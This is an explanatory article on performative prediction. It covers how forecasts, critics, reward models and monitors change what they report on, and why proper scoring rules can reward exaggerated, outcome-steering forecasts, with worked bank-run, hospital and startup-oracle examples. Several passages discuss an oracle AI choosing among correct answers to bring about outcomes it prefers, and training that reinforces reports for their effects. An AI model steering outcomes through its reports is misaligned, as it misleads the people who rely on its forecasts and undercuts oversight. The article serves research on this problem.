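# When reporting becomes acting: how AI monitors and predictors influence what they observe

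## Reports, responses and the systems that make them

A prediction about people can change the thing it predicts. A forecast that a road will be clear draws drivers onto it, and an election forecast may alter who turns out to vote. Researchers call a prediction performative when announcing it changes the outcome or data it describes. The subject began in economics and sociology and has since moved into machine learning, where developers build many systems solely to describe things, for example to estimate how likely an event is or to flag misbehaviour in another system. People act on these descriptions and training procedures use them, so the systems may influence what they observe.

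The standard example is an invented bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) sets it in 1932 at the Last National Bank, which is solvent and holds much of its resources in liquid form. One Wednesday, depositors who believe a false rumour that the bank is insolvent come to withdraw their money. Their queue convinces others, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. The rumour became true because depositors acted on it. Anyone who had spread it could then cite the failure as proof, which is why Merton warned that such prophecies perpetuate "a reign of error".

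To determine whether a rumour caused the damage, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes changing the belief, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the outcome changes. Merton's bank would have survived if its depositors had kept trusting it, whereas a bank that was already insolvent would have failed whatever they thought. But both cases leave the same record, a prediction of failure followed by a failure. Statistical models raise the same difficulty. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that a model can push outcomes into agreement with its own forecasts, and that someone looking only at the resulting data would think it was an excellent predictor with no influence on the outcomes.

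Merton's rumour has no author, and nobody marks it right or wrong afterwards. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put an AI in its place. A newspaper's system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers use the number when they decide whether to withdraw. If the newspaper also keeps score, the story has every link in a chain that applies to AI systems generally:

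observation → report → response → outcome → score or training update

The observation might be the bank's accounts. The report is any output offered as a description, such as a probability, a score, a critique or an alarm. Someone or something responds to the report, and an outcome follows. That outcome, or a person's judgement of it, determines the report's grade, which developers may use to train the next version of the system.

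How people respond to a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital cases. In one, a model rates a discharged patient as likely to return, the hospital arranges extra care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction defeats itself. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The first hospital's records now contain a "high-risk" patient who never came back, and a model retrained on them may learn to rate such patients as low-risk.

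Let q be the announced probability of an event, and let the response function f(q) be its actual probability once people have heard the announcement. For Halley's comet, which Merton used as his contrast, f is flat because no announcement changes the comet's orbit. For the bank, f rises with q, and for the readmitted patient it falls.

### From public prediction to oracle AI

Economists had worried about this before Merton. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the result, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome f(q) varies continuously with the forecast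 q, at least one forecast is a fixed point, where f(q) = q. Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy helped to bring about its own fulfilment. Merton had thought this peculiar to human affairs. In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls that he too once thought it separated the social from the natural sciences, but gave the idea up because expectations also help to produce what they anticipate in biology. His later view suits AI better, since what responds to a report there is often software. In 2012 *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined the "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, as a way to keep a superintelligent machine under control. It found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The term "performative prediction" comes from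 *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), which first circulated in 2020. Its opening example is again a bank, this time a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as risky, which makes default more likely.

### Forecasters, critics, reward models and monitors

A forecaster takes a question about an event and the available evidence, and outputs a probability. Depositors, traders, doctors and governments act on that probability. The older literature is about this case, and so is most of the mathematics.

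A critic reads a task and another model's attempt at it, such as a computer program, and produces a written evaluation or just a verdict. An engineer may rely on the verdict when deciding whether to accept the program. The model that wrote the program may revise it in response to the evaluation, or a training procedure may turn the verdict into a reward.

People play little part in the response to a reward model's scores. The model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers commonly fit it to human choices between pairs of answers, so that preferred answers score higher. A training algorithm then uses the scores to adjust a second model towards higher-scoring answers. Merton's depositors could have hesitated or asked the bank's president for his side, but the algorithm applies every score it receives, over a great many answers. The "outcome" in the chain is a changed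 model.

A monitor inspects another system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and outputs an alarm or a suspicion score. Software may then block the suspect action immediately, a person may investigate, or a company may delay a release. Developers may also use the alarms to train the monitored system, in which case the monitor serves as a reward model.

These are names for jobs rather than for types of machine, and one language model can do all four.

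### Scoring a forecast

The final link needs a way to score reports, and probabilities are hard to score. If a forecaster gives rain a 30 percent chance and it rains, the forecast was not clearly right or wrong. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a scoring scheme that would not distort the forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters could find themselves "playing the system" under the schemes then in use, issuing a forecast they did not believe because it would score better.

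Brier's remedy was to square the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting the event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. He added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2. A common version uses only the gap for the event and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the true probability of rain is p and the forecaster announces q. With probability p it rains and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

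p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore the only way to minimize the expected penalty. With p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 0.3, 0.22 for announcing 0.2, and 0.30 for announcing 0. Brier's example uses ten occasions with rain on three of them. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 on his doubled scale, and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.44.

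A scoring rule with this property is proper. Oesterheld and colleagues call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text, so proper scoring is important in current AI as well as in weather forecasting.

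The proof's one assumption is that p stays fixed while q varies. This holds for rain, but a forecast about a bank can change the probability of the outcome it predicts. If p = f(q), the second term becomes f(q)(1 − f(q)), which the forecaster can affect. That term is smallest when f(q) is near 0 or 1.

### What training does with the score

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent measures the network's error as a loss, works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves each one a small step in that direction. It then repeats this with more data.

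A toy forecaster has a single parameter, the probability q that it announces, currently 0.3. If the event happens, the slope of the Brier penalty at that point is −1.4, and moving q against the slope by 0.05 times its size raises q to 0.37. If the event does not happen, the slope is 0.6 and the same rule lowers q to 0.27. When the event happens 30 percent of the time, the larger steps up balance the more frequent steps down (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03), so q stays at 0.3 on average. Each slope is calculated with the outcome held fixed, so it does not account for the possibility that a different announcement would have led to a different outcome.

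Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of correct answers. The model produces an output and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely in future. The reward may come from a game score, a human rating or a reward model. The algorithm does not require information about how the reward came about. So if a forecaster learns by reinforcement from live results, and alarming forecasts earn good scores because they alarm people, the algorithm will tend to reinforce alarming forecasts, even if no developer intended it.

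### Effect, incentive and choice

People who worry that a predictor "influences the world" may mean that its reports have effects, that its training rewards it for those effects, or that it chooses its reports to produce them. People often conflate these claims when they argue about AI predictors. It is hard to tell when having effects leads to a reward for them, and when such a reward produces a system that chooses its reports to have those effects.

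Even a very simple process can produce a report that has effects. If a newspaper tossed a coin and printed the result as an official forecast of whether the bank would fail, the forecast could start a run. Biggs's test would confirm the forecast's influence but would not provide any information about coins.

A steering incentive, or reward for effects, exists only if outcomes feed back into training or selection. A forecaster trained only on records of old bank failures and never updated might set off a run, but no score from that run would change it. Outcomes do feed back when developers retrain on live results, or when they try several versions and keep the one with the best record. Suppose a bank is equally likely to fail or survive, and announcing a forecast of 0.5 in the newspaper doesn't change those odds. That honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25, whereas a forecast of 1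 would have a penalty of zero if announcing it made failure certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two ways of lowering a loss as learning, which fits the data as they stand, and steering, which moves the data to where the loss is smaller. Reward models usually have the effect without the incentive. They thoroughly reshape another model, but developers often hold them fixed while that model trains, and then nothing it does can change the reward model's own score.

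A system chooses its report if, roughly, it represents what different reports would bring about and picks among them on that basis. An incentive does not guarantee this. Suppose a company uses a hundred crude formulas in a hundred towns and keeps the one with the best Brier score. That formula may exaggerate every risk and score well because its forecasts started bank runs, although no part of it represents a depositor. Whether such selection could ever amount to agency is disputed. Choice also does not depend on the scoring rule. An analyst who has bet against the bank's shares may publish a gloomy forecast to cause a run, regardless of the effect on the analyst's record for accuracy.

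Theoretical work differs in whether it assumes that a predictor considers the effects of its reports. Oesterheld and colleagues model an expert who does, because it knows the response function and chooses the report that maximizes its expected score. Perdomo and colleagues analyse retraining without such foresight, in which developers repeatedly fit a model to the data that the previous model's deployment produced and then deploy the new one. A real system might resemble either, and which one it resembles depends at least as much on how its developers trained it as on how much its reports affect the world.

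## How a forecast changes the outcome it describes

Suppose that the bank in the newspaper example has a 30 percent chance of a run if the paper prints 0, and that every ten points added to the printed number create five points of real risk. The response function is then f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. If the paper prints 0.3, the risk becomes 0.45, so the forecast was too low. If it prints 0.9, the risk becomes 0.75, so the forecast was too high. Setting q equal to 0.3 + 0.5q gives q = 0.6, the only number that is still correct after the paper has printed it. (Whether a forecaster who wants a good score would print 0.6 is another matter.)

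The formula assumes that nothing else changes, including the bank's accounts and the readers' trust in the paper. The value f(0) is the risk after the paper prints 0. Printing 0 may reassure people, so f(0) can differ from the risk when the paper prints nothing. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private if it has no influence on events and public if it can change them. A correct forecast matches the probability of the event, and for a public forecast that means the probability after publication.

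### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating responses

A response is self-fulfilling if f rises with q, as it does for the bank. The outcome then moves in the same direction as the forecast, but not necessarily far enough to make the forecast correct. In the bank example, publishing 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the forecast by 0.3 but the risk by only 0.15, and every forecast except 0.6 turns out wrong.

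A response is self-defeating if f(q) falls as q rises, as it does for the discharged patient whose high rating brings extra care. Suppose the patient's real chance of returning is f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. A rating of 0.8 brings so much care that the chance drops to 0.32. A rating of 0.2 brings little, and the chance is 0.68. The only accurate rating is 0.5, which produces a chance of 0.5.

Whether f slopes up or down depends largely on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because waiting is dangerous when everyone else is withdrawing. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, because the best road is the one other drivers don't take. An election can have both kinds of voter.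 Simon's 1954 paper dealt with the bandwagon effect, in which a forecast of victory gains votes for the leading candidate, and the underdog effect, in which it gains votes for the trailing one.

### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

Morgenstern was pessimistic about economic forecasting because he thought a forecaster who tried to allow for the public's reaction would have to keep correcting the forecast forever. The public would react to each corrected forecast, which would then need another correction. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon avoided this regress by looking directly for a forecast that would still be correct after the public reacted to it.

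For a single event, let d(q) = f(q) − q be the gap between the outcome's probability and the forecast. Since f(q) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so d(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and d(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. If f is continuous, so is d. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that point f(q) = q.

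Simon's argument can also be drawn as a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. For forecasts over several outcomes, the argument requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule that turns each list of probabilities into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged.

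The proof holds even if repeated corrections never converge. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem as requiring convergence, supposing that a forecaster catches up with the public after a series of failed forecasts that approach some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. If the response is f(q) = 1 − q, for example, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 observes 0.7, corrects to 0.7, observes 0.3, and alternates between the two forever. Yet 0.5 is correct, and a forecaster who knew f could have announced it immediately.

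f is hard to know. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a commodity market, the public forecast affects suppliers' expectations about the price, and those expectations help set the price. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must therefore know every equation of the market, including how much suppliers believe the forecast. A correct forecast may exist that no forecaster will ever discover. The newspaper likewise needs to know how many of its readers trust it. If fewer did than it supposed, the slope of f might be 0.25 instead of 0.5. The correct forecast would then be 0.4, and if the newspaper printed 0.6, the actual risk would be only 0.45.

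People's belief in a forecast can also help make it correct. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the announcement, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one is not. This is because the announcement coordinates people who would otherwise be guessing about one another.

### Devices and thresholds that defeat every forecast

Without continuity, the guarantee no longer holds. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a hypothetical box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A short computer program could do the same. But a predictor who has to reveal the prediction to the box will always be wrong.

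Ismael argues against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intelligence with complete knowledge of a deterministic universe could predict everything in it. More knowledge or computing power doesn't help the predictor here. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, and that result would change the answer. An onlooker who sees "green" go into the box can easily predict red, even if they know less about the box than the predictor does, because their own forecast doesn't go into it.

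The box allows only two announcements, whereas the proof above allows every probability from 0 to 1. Suppose the box instead accepts a probability q of green. If it flashes green with probability 1 − q, the forecast 0.5 is correct. If it flashes green whenever q is below 0.5 and red otherwise, no forecast is correct, because f drops from 1 to 0 at q = 0.5 without touching the diagonal.

Ordinary institutions also use thresholds. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. Suppose a student's chance of graduating is 0.7 with the extra help and 0.4 without it, and the school helps anyone with a forecast below 0.5. A forecast below 0.5 then raises the student's chance to 0.7, while any other forecast leaves it at 0.4. No announced probability can be right, even though nobody at the school is trying to outwit the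 forecaster. The closest is 0.5, which is off by 0.1.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's problem in a less artificial setting, a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

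### Several correct answers

Existence theorems also do not establish how many fixed points there are. A continuous f that falls as q rises has exactly one, because a falling curve can meet the rising diagonal only once, but a rising f can have several. Oesterheld and colleagues note that f cannot have more than one if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast. If two different forecasts were both correct, their outcomes would differ by exactly as much as the forecasts, which the condition forbids. The newspaper's response has a slope of 0.5, so it satisfies this condition.

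Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a response that does not. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's formula for the response is

f(q) = q − (q − 0.1)(q − 0.8)(q − 0.9)(75q + 25)/36.

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so all three of these forecasts are correct. The formula gives the following values:

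| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

If an announcement differs from a fixed point by a small amount e, the outcome differs from it by about e times the slope of f there. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so the error shrinks by roughly half. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, so the error shrinks more slowly. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so the error grows. If the oracle announces 0.78, the chance becomes 0.776, and if people then act on 0.776, it falls further. With enough repetitions it ends at 0.1, while a start slightly above 0.8 ends at 0.9. The fixed point at 0.8 is therefore unstable, and it separates the starting points that lead to 0.1 from those that lead to 0.9.

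Instability matters only when people keep revising the forecast. If it is announced just once, any forecast from 0.78 to 0.91 comes true to within half a percentage point, because the curve runs so close to the diagonal there. An auditor would need the records of thousands of comparable startups to detect an error that small. So besides the three exact answers, an oracle can give any answer in this range and nobody could, in practice, fault it.

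So the oracle can't choose which number to report on accuracy alone. The founder's company will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9, and either forecast would be right. Heitzig argues that choosing between such answers is an act, because nothing in the question determines the choice. Heitzig accepts that oracles influence outcomes, since people consult them in order to act on the answers, but worries that a capable system could learn to use whatever discretion it has to bring about outcomes it prefers.

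Requiring stability would not remove the discretion, because it rules out 0.8 but leaves 0.1 and 0.9. Another possible rule starts from the chance of success if the oracle declined to answer, which is 0.4 in Heitzig's example, and follows the reactions from there to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and eventually 0.1. The founder might object that this rule leaves her company with a 0.1 chance of success when a forecast of 0.9 would have been just as true. Always reporting the highest fixed point would please her, but it would be a terrible rule for a bank. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so this rule would select a 90 percent chance of a run. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a rule picks out in advance.

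The extreme case is f(q) = q, where every forecast is correct. Ismael constructs such a question by asking an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be true, so the requirement to be truthful doesn't limit which answer it can give. If the display also affects other things, the oracle can choose whichever answer has the effects it prefers. Ismael thinks human decisions work in much the same way. A person who settles the question "What will I decide?" cannot be wrong about it, and the answer helps determine what happens next.

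### Finding a correct forecast, and whether it is worth having

The 1954 theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find one when f is unknown. Perdomo gives a method that works even if f has jumps. The forecaster issues forecasts and records what happens, without needing a model of the public.

The method uses algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Some of these algorithms keep their errors small on average against every possible opponent. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict than the worst opponent, so the same guarantee applies.

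One of these algorithms, K29, keeps a record of its past errors, each calculated as the outcome minus the forecast. For any candidate forecast, it adds up those errors, typically giving more weight to those from similar cases and forecasts. A positive total suggests that forecasts like the candidate have been too low, and a negative total that they have been too high. The algorithm looks for a candidate that makes the total zero, and announces 0 or 1 if the total never crosses zero. The search again relies on the intermediate value theorem, but this time the algorithm's weights must be continuous, while the public's reaction need not be.

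After n rounds, the finished predictor picks one of the n prediction rules it has used, at random, and applies it. Perdomo proves that its forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and under a chosen set of finer tests, such as whether they match among applicants of a certain age. The remaining mismatch shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. That rate can't be improved in general even when forecasts don't influence outcomes, so by this standard forecasting is about as easy when they do.

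The forecaster must choose at random, and this weakens what "correct" means. Perdomo considers an event with f(q) = q + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and f(q) = q − 0.01 for forecasts above it. Any single forecast is wrong by one percentage point, but a forecaster who tosses a coin between 0.5 and a slightly higher number will be right on average, because the two errors cancel. The finer tests don't detect the errors either, provided that they vary continuously with the forecast and so treat two almost identical numbers almost identically. Similarly, if the red and green box has its threshold at 0.5, a forecaster who picks at random between 0.49 and 0.51 will see green half the time, which matches the average forecast. But anyone who knows how the box works and hears the forecast can tell for certain which light will flash.

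Such a forecast can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the coin-tossing forecaster incurs a Brier penalty of about 0.25, and no fixed forecast does worse there. Someone who always announced 0 would incur only 0.01, because the event would then happen one time in a hundred. No one could see this problem in the forecaster's records, because an event forecast at about one half would happen about half the time.

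Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That follows if "good" means a low penalty, but forecasts with opposite effects can have the same low penalty. Suppose the event is a bank run, and always announcing 1 makes it happen 99 times in a hundred. The penalty is 0.01, and a forecast that nearly eliminates runs can have the same penalty.

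## What scoring rules reward when the forecast matters

In the newspaper example, a false forecast can earn a better score than a true one. With the response f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, the fixed point is 0.6, but the expected Brier penalty for printing q is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.3 − 0.1q,

which keeps falling as q rises. Printing 0.6 costs 0.24 and printing 1 costs 0.20. An editor who knows the response and cares only about the score will therefore announce that a run is certain. The run then happens 80 percent of the time, so the forecast is off by twenty points, and the bank is in more danger than it would have been after an honest forecast.

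The table splits the penalty into its two terms: inaccuracy, the squared gap (q − f(q))², and unpredictability, f(q)(1 − f(q)).

| Printed forecast | Actual risk | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Moving from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but takes away 0.08 of unpredictability.

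The editor gains less from exaggerating when readers trust the paper less. If the actual risk after a forecast of q is f(q) = 0.48 + 0.2q, the honest forecast is again 0.6, and the expected penalty is 0.48 − 0.76q + 0.6q². The penalty is lowest at a forecast of about 0.633, where the actual risk is about 0.607. This exaggeration is small, and it lowers the expected penalty by less than 0.001 compared with the honest forecast.

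Calculus separates the two pressures on the editor. The penalty changes with q at the rate

2(q − f(q)) − f′(q)(2q − 1),

where f′(q) is the slope of the response. The first term pushes the forecast towards the actual risk. The second is there because a forecast above 0.5 costs less if the run happens than if it doesn't, so the editor gains by making the run likelier. The two balance where

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − 0.5).

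The error is thus the influence of the forecast multiplied by its distance from 0.5. Even slight influence produces some exaggeration. Because the gap between forecast and truth is squared, a small first step away from the truth lowers the score very little, while the gain from shifting the outcome begins immediately. If the response is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the balance point is the worst forecast instead of the best, and the editor scores best by printing 0 or 1.

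### Why no proper rule guarantees honesty

Oesterheld and colleagues examined strictly proper scoring rules in general, not just Brier's, assuming that only the expert, and not the principal who sets the rule, knows the response function. They call a report performatively optimal if it has the best expected score after accounting for its effect on the outcome. They treat a fixed point as the honest report because it matches what the expert believes will happen given that report. For the bank, 1 is performatively optimal and 0.6 is honest. They use this standard of honesty because people can base decisions on a number that is close to the real probability. They acknowledge that the standard is incomplete, since ideally a very capable oracle would not think about influencing the world at all.

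No strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report optimal for every response function. The proof starts from f(q) = q, where every report is accurate. Under Brier's rule, an accurate report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while an accurate report of 1 has none. Every strictly proper rule similarly favors some accurate reports over others, because the expected score of an accurate report is a strictly convex function of the probability, and such a function cannot reach its highest value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the response changes slightly, to f(q) = 0.03 + 0.95q. The only honest report is now 0.6, which still has an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 1 makes the event 98 percent likely and has an expected penalty of only 0.02. A small change in the response changes the expected scores only slightly, so the report that scored better before still does, even though it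 is no longer accurate.

A second theorem shows that this is typical. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that gives no special weight to exceptional cases, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. Under Brier's rule, this follows from the balance condition, since the error is zero only if the response is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 0.5. A fixed point at 0 or 1 can still be optimal. If announcing that a bank run is certain makes it certain, the announcement is both honest and optimal, even though it causes the bank to fail.

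Limiting a forecast's influence limits its error. If the slope of the response never exceeds L, a performatively optimal Brier forecast of a single event is wrong by at most L/2. When L is below 1, the forecast also lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. A slope of 0.2 allows an error of up to ten percentage points. A straight-line response with that slope and a fixed point at 0.875 reaches this limit, because the best report is 1 and the event then happens 90 percent of the time. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, the bounds are exact for straight-line responses with slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because the event's probability stays close to the report and no report can exceed 1.

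The bound on error limits how badly a forecast misinforms its readers, but it does not limit how much the forecast steers the outcome. In the tilted example, the dishonest report is off by only two points, yet it raises the probability of the event from 60 to 98 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The optimal report was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy responses, so we can infer little from them about any real public, but the results do not suggest that the problem vanishes when a forecast covers more outcomes.

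### How much a better rule can do

For a single event, a principal can make the error as small as desired by choosing another proper rule, provided that the slope of the response has a known limit. Let D(q) be the amount by which the expert's score is higher if the event happens than if it does not. For any smooth proper rule, the balance condition becomes

q − f(q) = f′(q) × D(q)/D′(q),

where D′(q) is the rate at which D grows with q. Under Brier's rule, D(q) is 2q − 1 and grows at a rate of 2, which gives the earlier formula. To shrink the error everywhere, D must grow quickly compared with its own size, and exponential functions do this. If D(q) = e^(Kq), the error is f′(q)/K. With K = 50, the editor facing the original response would print 0.62, and the actual risk would be 0.61.

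Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules in their proof but consider them impractical. The penalty for a small misreport also grows exponentially with the forecast probability. With K = 50, the penalty is over four thousand times as large near 2/3 as it is for the same misreport near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might forecast much worse around 1/2, because mistakes there would hardly affect its score, and nobody would pay a human expert millions in one range and cents in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this defect, even among moderate probabilities.

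An exponential rule also makes D always positive, so the expert always scores better if the event occurs. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the expert's best report is therefore close to 0.9. A mirror-image rule would favour the lowest fixed point, but the principal would have to know in advance which direction was safe. Brier's rule does no better on this bank. Announcing 1 produces a run 94.6 percent of the time and has an expected loss of 0.054, lower than the 0.09 for the perfectly accurate and much safer forecast of 0.1.

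Even the impractical remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, such as when the newspaper forecasts whether the bank will suffer a run, survive alone or merge with a rival. For any proper rule the principal picks, there is some way the outcome could respond to the forecast, within the permitted slope, that leads to an error above a certain minimum. When the forecast's influence is weak, that minimum is at least proportional to the influence.

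Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, reach their own general impossibility result for classical scoring rules. They propose instead to score a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it brought about. In terms of the Brier score, this keeps the inaccuracy part of the penalty and drops the unpredictability part, so a forecast of 0.6 receives no penalty and a forecast of 1 receives a penalty of 0.04.

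The squared gap can be estimated without knowing f(q) from two independent yes-or-no outcomes of the same forecast. If each outcome y is counted as 1 or 0, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages exactly (q − f(q))². One outcome is too few because, for a given forecast, the average of any score based on it is linear in f(q), while the squared gap is quadratic. The newspaper would therefore need two comparable banks whose depositors react to the same number without affecting each other, and a unique historical event has no such pair. Where the data exist, the forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome predictable. If there are several fixed points, however, they all tie at zero, so the score does not favor any of them.

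### Audits and fixed salaries

Principals can also investigate the expert. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit to the usual scoring problem and asks whether the threat of a penalty makes the expert report honestly. The expert's job is to report p, the event's probability before anyone announces anything. Chan considers two ways the report might then change the event's probability.

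Under "drift", the probability moves a fraction α of the way from p towards the report, so f(q) = αq + (1 − α)p. The example f(q) = 0.48 + 0.2q has p = 0.6 and α = 0.2. Under "reversion", a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The strength of the pull is 4(q − 0.5)², so a forecast of 0.5 has no effect and a forecast of 0 or 1 pulls the probability all the way to 0.5.

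Under reversion, where a forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, scoring rules reward understatement instead of exaggeration. Suppose a candidate would win 90 percent of the time if no forecast discouraged her supporters from voting. Under Brier's rule, the forecaster's best report is about 0.70, after which she wins about 83 percent of the time. Understating her chances keeps her supporters voting, which makes the result more predictable. Reporting the fixed point, about 0.78, where the forecast matches her resulting chance of winning, would score worse.

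Chan lets the expected fine grow with the distance between the report q and p. In the drift example, with a fine of c(q − p)², the expert's best report falls from 0.633 with no fine to 0.6125 when c = 1 and about 0.602 when c = 10, but it never reaches p, which is 0.6. Chan proves that under either model and any strictly proper rule, no fine of this kind, however large, makes p the best report unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The fine is nearly flat close to p, so it does little to deter a slight misreport.

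The proposed solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The expert receives a fixed positive amount minus the expected fine. Only the fine now depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report is p. For a human expert, this amounts to a salary plus the risk of an investigation, in which the user might, for example, subpoena documents.

The expert's incentive to report honestly comes entirely from the audit. Boeken and colleagues note that a constant scoring rule is trivially proper whenever a correct forecast exists, so they exclude such rules. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm, and that the assumed fine already depends on knowing p, which is what the user wanted from the expert. A false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one. The model also assumes that the expert already knows p, but a real expert has to learn it and needs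 a reason to make the effort.

Using p as the target has a further problem. Under drift, p is also the fixed point, so an honest expert's forecast is correct both before and after the announcement. Under reversion, p and the fixed point differ. An audited expert would have to announce the candidate's original 90 percent chance of winning, but the announcement itself would lower that chance to 64 percent.

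### Beliefs that make themselves true

The same arithmetic appears in a philosophical debate about belief. Accuracy-first epistemology holds that the basic good of a belief is its closeness to the truth, and that rules of rational belief are good means of achieving it. Its defenders often measure accuracy with the Brier score. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged them with cases in which holding a belief changes the facts. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) describe three of these cases and reply to them.

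In "Leap", Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will, so the response is f(q) = q. Any degree of confidence matches his chance exactly, but confidence x has an expected penalty of x(1 − x), so only complete certainty of success or of failure guarantees a perfect score. Greaves described feeling pulled both ways. In "Promotion", Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she doubts that he will, and her chance is 1 − x if her confidence is x. The pull is weaker here because a confidence of 0.5 both matches her chance and has the lowest expected penalty.

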